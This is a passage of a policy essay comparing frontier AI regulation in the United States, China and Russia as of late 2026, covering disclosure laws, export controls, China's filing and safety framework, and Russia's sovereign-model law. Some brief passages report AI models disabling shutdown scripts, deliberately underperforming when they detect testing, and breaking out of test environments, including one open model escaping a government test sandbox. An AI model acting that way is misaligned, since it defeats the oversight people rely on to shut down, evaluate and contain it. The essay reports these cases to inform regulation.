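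Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

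The auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework is good enough. A company that promised to test each model for biological risks using a weak test could pass if it ran the test as described.

### How one state can set a national standard

The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" in the 1990s after the state's strict rules on car emissions. Carmakers met the rules to sell in a large market, and other states then adopted them. AI safety frameworks could spread more easily, because a company gains little from writing a separate one for each state, and anyone can read a framework once it is on the company's website. California also has around 39 million people and one of the world's largest economies, so leaving would be costly for a developer.

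Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common regulatory model emerging, while Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork. A developer can handle most of the differences by following the strictest version of each rule. For example, if a company concludes on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has caused a reportable incident, New York and Illinois require a report by 4 March and California by 16 March. The company will probably write one report and send it to all three states by 4 March.

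Companies that follow all three state statutes nationwide will face a national standard stricter than any one of them. They will report on New York's deadline, undergo Illinois's audits and follow California's whistleblower rules.

The states also allow federal standards to substitute for their own. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaches California law. The standard can come from a federal guidance document, so California could make otherwise voluntary guidance enforceable. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

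### The federal routes

Congress has the most power. It could pass a statute imposing duties on every frontier developer in the country, and it could preempt (override) state laws. It has not yet passed such a statute.

A president can act faster but with less force, because an executive order can bind companies only where an existing statute lets an agency give them instructions. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws does not itself override them, as JD Supra points out.

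Agencies can also apply older laws to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against a developer that misled customers about its safety tests. It can also demand information, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. But the FTC's power to punish false claims about safety tests does not require companies to conduct those tests.

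The government can also set conditions as a customer. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure that the systems they use are robust, steerable and controllable, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An essay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that what governments and businesses require and buy over the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale, and on whose terms.

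That seems too strong for frontier developers, who also sell to many private customers and can turn down a contract. But federal contracts have an unusual effect in California, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. Federal buyers could therefore weaken the state's rules for a particular company as well as add to them.

### Export controls on chips

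The United States' most forceful AI rules concern hardware. The Commerce Department requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

The October 2023 version of the rules scores each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training frontier models, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

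These controls also cover certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software, under the foreign direct product rule. Chip designers rely on American software, and advanced factories use American equipment, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei that broke a version of this rule. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

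If leading means constraining frontier developers in practice, export controls may be the United States' strongest claim to leadership. But they mostly constrain Chinese developers, and they limit how much computing power those developers can buy but don't require them to test their models or make them safer. A country could enforce chip controls effectively and still have no influence on how other countries regulate AI models.

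The federal government came close to using export law on models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply. Trump evidently saw export controls partly as something to bargain with. That December he said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

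### What binds developers federally now

As of December 2026, frontier developers must comply with export controls, consumer protection law and the other federal laws that apply to large companies, along with any federal contracts they have signed. None of these laws requires a developer to write a safety framework, test a frontier model for catastrophic risks or tell the government that a model has escaped its controls.

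The administration has sought voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

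Five days later Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is another of its four leaders. At its first official meeting on 15 October the force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

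Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the president's science advisers will prepare a report for the force on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Michael will build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

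The task force therefore looks like a body that coordinates agencies and gathers information. Its leaders have warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", and companies may well listen, because they want federal contracts and goodwill. But the warning doesn't create a legal duty. To punish a company for reporting late, the government would need a statute, or an agency acting under one.

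### Why American governments regulate and why they hold back

States have an economic reason to keep their rules light. California benefits from the jobs and tax revenue that AI companies bring, and its legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. These concerns help explain why the law requires companies to disclose information rather than get approval before releasing a model.

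Rivalry with China has more mixed effects. Trump said that the Super Intelligence Force would help the United States lead in a technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Officials who believe they are in a race will hesitate to slow their own companies. But they also have a reason to restrict chip exports, and they will probably want developers to guard their model weights closely, since a rival that stole the weights would get the model without paying to train it.

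Many voters worry about more immediate problems, such as losing their jobs, what chatbots say to their children, and how much electricity and water data centres use. Trump has said the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

None of the three frontier laws addresses these worries directly, since their definition of catastrophic risk covers only large-scale deaths, injuries and property damage. States deal with the other concerns in separate laws. In October 2025, for example, California enacted rules requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Public concern could therefore produce many binding American AI rules that barely affect how a company trains or tests a frontier model,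 though it may still make legislators more willing to regulate the industry in general.

### Do disclosure laws constrain anyone?

Critics can fairly object that the state laws let developers set their own limits. A company writes its own framework, decides which capabilities are too dangerous and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. None of the three laws expressly gives officials the power to delay a release or recall a model, which the European Commission has. The fines for breaking the safety rules apply only to large frontier developers, even though smaller ones must also report incidents. California's legislators partly conceded the objection in SB 53, writing that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

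Defenders reply that the laws make published commitments enforceable. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model to see whether it could help build biological weapons. Before 2026, a company that skipped the test to beat a competitor risked little more than embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, or for making a false statement if it claimed to have run the test. A safety employee can report the skipped test with legal protection, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois should look for it.

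This reply is persuasive for companies that have already made specific promises, but a company can still change its promises. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so it could drop its commitment to outside testing, release the model and explain why several weeks later. Its report on the new model would have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so it could not hide the missing test for long. Public criticism might deter it more than the fine.

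A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A lawyer might advise a developer to replace "we will test every model" with "we consider appropriate testing". New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A court may have to decide how much detail is enough.

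## Why China might lead

China, unlike California and the EU, makes developers get approval before releasing a model, at least for public services that could influence public opinion. A company that wants to launch a chatbot there must first carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC, China's main AI regulator. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, described this as a licensing requirement that no other country had for such services.

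Supporters of this approach also point to how early and quickly China's regulators act. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which predate the AI Act, took four months from draft to application, and the rules on AI companions took about seven. Many Chinese experts believe that their country already has a fairly comprehensive system while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Some ask why Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader of the conversation on AI safety.

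Chinese authorities have also used their control over launches against foreign products. Zhang notes that by February 2023 they had told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to build ChatGPT into their platforms. That summer, Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store on official orders. A developer that the CAC turns away can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas one that breaks California's law risks a fine.

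### The rules in order

China has no single AI law. Its regulators write a separate measure for each technology as it spreads, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach.

The first of these measures took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, articles or products a person sees next. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must give extra protection to children, older people and platform workers such as couriers. The measure also introduced algorithm registration, known as filing. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must file its algorithm and undergo a security assessment. Later rules reuse that phrase, which is broad enough to cover most chatbots.

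The CAC issued its next measure, on "deep synthesis", on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deep synthesis means using AI to generate or substantially alter text, images, audio or video, as in a deepfake. Since January 2023, providers have had to verify users' real names, manage what people make with their tools and label synthetic content. The measure also puts duties on companies that supply the underlying technology.

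The Interim Measures of August 2023 extended filing requirements to generative AI services. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, prevent unlawful or discriminatory output, handle complaints and safeguard minors.

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label and tell users when content comes from AI, so a video should keep its label as it moves from one app to another.

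An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 put AI into a national statute for the first time. Its new Article 20 directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. The article sets no detailed duties for companies, but regulators can cite it as the basis for new rules.

Regulators then turned to subjects the older rules had barely covered. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued rules on ethics review, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects, including some highly autonomous systems for settings where a failure could endanger people, need a second review by experts.

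Eight days later the CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on companion services, meaning chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction. Providers must make clear that the companion is a machine and guard against emotional dependence. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services.

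In May the CAC and other departments published guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Officials named "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Because these are guidelines, a regulator would probably need another rule to punish a company that ignored them.

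### Taking a companion app through filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a companion app for adults. The app would talk to many people, so the CAC would probably treat it as able to influence public opinion.

The company starts by checking its training data and testing the model. It can follow requirements that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024 and that later became a recommended national standard. Under the 2024 text, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

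The company then sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing. If the CAC approves the service, it adds it to a public list and the company can launch.

The app may need another security assessment as it grows. Regulators' December 2025 draft of the companion rules would require one when an app reaches either one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

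This process constrains the company far more directly than California's disclosure rules would, because the company cannot sell its product until the CAC accepts the filing. But it could pass all of these tests without finding out whether its model can copy itself to another server or help someone plan a cyberattack from start to finish.

### Who writes the rules and which ones bind

The Communist Party's leaders set the direction, and state bodies turn it into law and policy. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes statutes. It has a comprehensive AI law on its work plan, though nobody has published an official draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations and national plans. The CAC and the ministries write most of the rules that apply specifically to AI.

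The CAC is also a Party body (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). It writes rules, manages filings, leads enforcement and supervises TC260. Other agencies have narrower roles. For example, the police pursue AI-assisted fraud, and the market regulator deals with misleading claims about AI products.

| Issuing body | Type of text | Example | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
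| National People's Congress | Statute | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| State Council | National plan | "AI+" initiative | No; it directs officials |
| CAC and ministries | Administrative measures | Interim Measures on generative AI | Yes |
| CAC and ministries | Guidelines | Guidelines on AI agents | Not by themselves |
| Standardization Administration | Mandatory standard (GB) | Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | Yes |
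| Standardization Administration | Recommended standard (GB/T) | Security requirements for generative AI | No, but regulators use them to judge compliance |
| TC260 | Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No |

The boundary between binding and recommended texts matters less in China than this table suggests. A company that needs the CAC to accept its filing has a strong reason to follow a recommended standard that CAC officials use. The EU expressly allows companies to meet the law in other ways, but a company in China would struggle to argue that it had done so.

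### What Framework 3.0 covers

Chinese officials have set out their thinking on severe AI risks mostly in a voluntary framework. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance, and has updated it every September since. In the 2024 version, TC260 could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and competing with humans for control. A year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

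TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that developers and testers have already reported. Some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. The framework's principles include keeping AI under human control at all times.

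TC260 identifies four weak points in agents: they may have more permissions than they need, misread their goals, call tools that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on corrupted memory. It also considers that an agent might start a cyberattack without being asked, because the attack helps it finish a legitimate task. An appendix sets out how to manage these risks.

TC260 acknowledges that users can weaken or remove the safeguards on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards and users can't adjust them. Both criticisms are fair, but the second also suits Chinese companies, which compete largely through open models.

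The framework adds a list of things that people who download open models must not do. A state television interviewer called these red lines, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). However, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed for the same programme, said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

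TC260's priorities are mixed. It calls for research into shared international rules on catastrophic AI risk but describes promoting innovation as the first priority. Its list of safety risks includes other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

### What China's leaders want from the rules

Social stability is China's first priority, which is why its rules concentrate on what the public sees. According to Zhang, China regulated AI so early mainly because it feared losing control over public discussion. In April 2018 Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, because it had circulated inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its recommendation algorithm. Officials told the company to add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values. The first algorithm rules took effect nearly four years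 later.

This concern was still present in September 2026, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk that began with political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese mainly debate control against speed. This difference is important for frontier models because an official worried about control may consider a very capable model safe if it avoids political subjects.

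China's leaders also want growth, and for that they value widespread use of AI as much as having the most advanced models. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Officials have reason to be careful with companies because a crackdown on technology firms between 2020 and 2022 frightened investors and discouraged new businesses.

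American chip controls have made technological independence more urgent for China. Chen described advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He proposed remedies including stronger domestic technology and tighter oversight. A government that wants its own companies to replace foreign suppliers will hesitate to slow them down.

China's remaining motive is international standing, which it has gained partly by giving AI models away. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and access to Chinese models could attract members.

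These aims conflict most over open-weight models. Releasing them wins users and goodwill abroad, but officials lose control over how people use them. President Xi Jinping reflected both concerns in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where he called for seizing a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports, and said that AI should always remain under human control.

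### How strict the rules are in practice

Zhang mainly argues that China's AI rules look stricter than they are. She borrows the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that law has "expressive power", meaning that it can change behaviour without punishing anyone by showing people what the government wants and helping them coordinate. In her view, the Interim Measures and similar local laws give the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to signal to companies, investors and local officials that the state supports AI.

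Zhang gives several reasons to expect China to regulate AI leniently. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies some of them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own projects. The economy was weak when the CAC wrote the Interim Measures, and American export controls had made falling behind more damaging. Harms such as discrimination and job losses had not yet threatened political stability. Zhang concludes that leniency could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but that regulators might then react too slowly to prevent an accident or even a disaster.

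The Interim Measures fit this account, since the CAC relaxed several requirements between the draft and the final text. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written after the framework's second version appeared in 2025, also found that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue more binding rules.

Events since then have weakened the argument. The labelling rules and the ethics committees are compulsory, and the ministries removed a phrase from the draft ethics rules that would have required committees only "where conditions permit". In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against companies that had skipped filing, trained on improper data, failed to label content or spread false information. In June it opened a platform for the public to report violations. By then, a company would have taken a considerable risk by treating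 the rules as a friendly signal.

But the rules on AI companions show that regulators still listen to industry. The draft covered all human-like AI, while the final version covers only continuous emotional interaction and exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. Regulators dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user is suicidal, and renamed a chapter on "service regulation" to put "promotion" first. Over the same months, they tightened protections for children.

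Chinese courts seem fairly lenient too. The Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software in an opinion covered by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Under this approach, a provider is liable for harm caused by its chatbot only if the provider was at fault. According to the court's commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers, so companies that build agents may face a higher standard.

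Zhang's account therefore still describes how China treats its AI industry in general, but it understates how firmly officials enforce rules on subjects they care about, which are mostly public content, children and registration. The 2026 campaign was real enforcement, but none of its main targets was a company that had failed to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

### Public content and severe risks

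China's Interim Measures do not cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own research, whereas California's reporting duty does cover such use. China's ethics review could apply to such a project before training begins, but a committee inside the company would normally do the first review.

Filing leaves another gap for open-weight models. It covers the chatbot that a company runs in China, where the company can filter answers and correct mistakes, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model abroad without those filters. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's best public model on a popular coding leaderboard. In August it bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

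The Chinese government could have stopped the open release of Kimi K3 and two other leading Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see these releases as an unacceptable risk. Officials may become more cautious. China adopted new export controls on AI in the autumn, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes them in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

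China's first national standards on AI security have similar limits. They continued to focus on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Lee reports that developers worry more about politically sensitive content than about any future capability threshold, because a content violation could jeopardise their business. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results.

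Content rules offer some protection against severe risks. Instructions for a weapon would be unlawful content, so the filing requirement gives a chatbot's provider a reason to prevent them. Real-name registration may also deter some people from asking. These safeguards do much less against a model that acts on its own, since it may cause harm without producing any forbidden text.

The best argument for future Chinese leadership is that the CAC already has a procedure to which it could add tests for severe risks. It could require a developer to show, before filing, that its model does not evade shutdown or break out of test environments. Companies already submit test results, and the CAC decides whether to accept them. TC260 has proposed eight new standards on agents and wants to prioritise six of them over the next year or two. If the CAC made standards like these a condition of launch, China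 would have a pre-release safety check that neither the EU nor California has. China would still need a separate rule for open weights and for models that stay inside a laboratory.

It is unclear whether Chinese leaders want such a check. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, took a graver view in November 2026, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in a publication of such authority. The article did not call for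 slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

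## Why Russia seeks its own rules

Russia's government wants AI that no foreign country can switch off. According to Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделями* (2026), President Vladimir Putin warned against depending on an external "off switch". In November 2026, he proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036. A February 2024 update to the strategy had already named sanctions by "unfriendly countries" as a new challenge, according to the state news agency TASS.

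The law Putin signed in July 2026 serves this aim mainly by rewarding companies that build or adapt models in Russia. Most of its conditions concern who owns the developer, where the data centres are and what values the model's output reflects. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted to "give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

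### From experiments to a statute

Russia at first regulated AI lightly. Laws passed in 2020 created experimental legal regimes, which let companies test technologies such as driverless vehicles under exemptions from ordinary rules. In October 2021, companies including Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, its main search company, signed a voluntary code of ethics. Neither step put general duties on developers of AI models.

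The draft law that officials published on 18 March 2026 was far more ambitious. *Закон об ИИ в России*, a law firm's guide to the draft, describes duties for developers, operators, service owners and users across the whole AI market. Developers would have had to model the likely risks of their systems, and operators would have had to record incidents and immediately suspend any system that threatened people's lives or state security. Citizens could have demanded an explanation of an automated decision and a review by a human, and officials could have carried out unscheduled inspections. The draft also required labels on AI-generated audio and video.

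Businesses and the presidential council on civil legislation objected to the draft. The council's experts found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. By May the government had removed limits on the data developers could use for training, according to *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June it shortened the bill, made labelling optional and left liability to later rules, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports.

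The government also dropped a planned ban on foreign models that month. CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026) adds that businesses would not have to move all their systems to Russian models. The reversal was sensible because many Russian products depend on foreign models.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, then passed the bill in all three readings within two days, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026). It finished on 8 July, and the official text of the signed law appeared on 26 July. The developer duties that survived do not include the March draft's requirements to record incidents and suspend dangerous systems, which were the parts closest to what the EU and California now demand of frontier developers.

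### What the law covers and who holds the powers

The law applies to "large foundation models", which it defines as programs that learn from data and perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above a human's. They must also be useful for many tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters. Almost any modern language model meets the other conditions, so in practice the parameter count usually determines whether the law applies. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that businesses now typically use models with three billion parameters or more. The law does not cover specialised systems, such as a website's recommendation algorithm.

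The president approves the national AI strategy. The government, meaning the prime minister and cabinet, coordinates the agencies, chooses the support measures and sets the terms of access to state data. The Ministry of Digital Development studies how the models are developing and proposes improvements to the rules, according to a client note from the law firm Firm.One, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026).

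The government's most important new power is to decide where organisations may use only approved Russian models. It plans to start with critical infrastructure, according to Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026). If it reserved power station control systems for these models, for example, a foreign supplier would lose that business however safe its model was. Organisations that already run other models in a reserved area may keep them until September 2032, provided the data stay in Russia.

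### Sovereign and national models

A model can be approved as sovereign or national only if Russian public bodies, or Russian citizens without a second nationality, control more than half of the votes in the company behind it. Denuo points out that a foreign partner could still hold a minority stake. The company must answer users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. A large model is not subject to these data rules merely because it has a billion parameters.

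A sovereign model must be developed entirely by a Russian company that can reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components if they have an open-source licence, but its Russian developer must still determine and be able to change the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure and adjustable parameters.

A bank in Moscow could download an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, train it further on Russian documents, run it in its own data centre and seek national status for it. The model would not qualify for sovereign status, because the bank could not repeat Alibaba's original training.

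Both kinds of model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of 2022 lists these values, which include patriotism, strong families, collectivism and historical memory. Under draft rules described in Коммерсантъ's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026), the bank's application would go through these steps:

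1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences examines the model for compliance with the law and traditional values.
2. The digital ministry checks the application and sends it to the security agencies for their agreement.
3. A commission on digital development makes the final decision.
4. If the commission approves, the model enters a public register and its developer gets priority for state support.

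The bank could also decide not to apply. The values check is voluntary, and passing it opens the way to state support, including public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). China's filing system, by contrast, is one that a public chatbot must pass before launch. The Russian check would become nearly compulsory for suppliers in any area that the government reserved for approved models.

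Approved developers also get better access to training data. They may use state data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and may ask for datasets not yet in the official catalogues, according to ПРАЙМ's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026).

The copyright rule may be worth more. Training a sovereign or national model on a protected work does not infringe copyright if the developer obtained its copy lawfully, or if the work is public and no technical barrier restricts analysis. For example, a developer may train on an open news site but may not bypass a paywall. Denuo expects this use to be free of charge, while data protection law still applies to any personal data on the site. Companies without either status do not get the exemption, so Russia is using copyright to subsidize the models it approves.

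### What binds companies now

According to Pepeliaev Group's breakdown, Russia's AI law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on approved models, labelling and developers' duties do not apply until 1 March 2027. This largely resolves a disagreement among Russian sources. Парламентская газета's *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) gives March 2027 for the main part, while a researcher quoted in Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) gives September 2026 for the principal provisions.

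| Provision | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users who owns generated works and on what terms they may use them | September 2026 | Binding, with no penalty in the law itself |
| Copyright exemption for training | September 2026 | In force, but no model can hold the necessary status yet |
| Sovereign and national status | March 2027 | Procedure in draft |
| Security measures, operating rules and documentation for approved models | March 2027 | Not yet binding |
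| Tools for labelling content on large websites | March 2027 | Not yet binding |
| Areas reserved for approved models | March 2027 | Awaiting government rules |

The digital ministry opened a package of draft rules to public consultation on 27 November. Three days later the independent television channel Дождь found the draft resolution on checking models, according to its report *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The Duma may also change the law itself. Its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, promised to return to the main provisions before the end of the year, according to Государственная Дума's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

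### How much AI Russia can build

Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's committee on information policy, presented the bill by describing a three-way AI race between China, the United States and Russia. Russia's inclusion is hard to defend given the figures in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital spending of $635 billion to $665 billion for 2026, at least 250 times as much. The comparison is rough because the American total includes buildings and equipment for other cloud services, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. The American developer xAI already runs a single campus near Memphis at 1.3 gigawatts.

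Sanctions make it difficult for Russia to catch up. Western export controls have blocked official imports of Nvidia's leading AI chips since 2022, and unofficial imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first. Russia's own Baikal AI chips should arrive around 2029 or 2030. Even a company that found enough chips might struggle to power them, because utilities in the Moscow region are refusing to connect new data centres.

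Developers have responded by building on Chinese models. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested five leading Russian models and concluded that four were based on Alibaba's Qwen, bne IntelliNews reports. Yandex wrote in its own documentation that it started its Alice AI model from the weights of Qwen3-235B, which cut training time about tenfold. The exception was Sber's GigaChat, which failed some fairly basic tasks in the newspaper's tests and whose developers acknowledged taking inspiration from China's DeepSeek V3.

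By a rough calculation, this is far from the frontier. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. That training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. If Yandex's further training added a tenth, the total would be about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

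The law's two categories fit this situation closely. GigaChat is the obvious candidate for sovereign status, and the national category gives companies that adapt Qwen a way to qualify too. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software group InfoWatch, complained that the law would cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex. Firm.One sees a related risk that state support and reserved markets could help make the approved developers dominant.

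### The case for Russian influence

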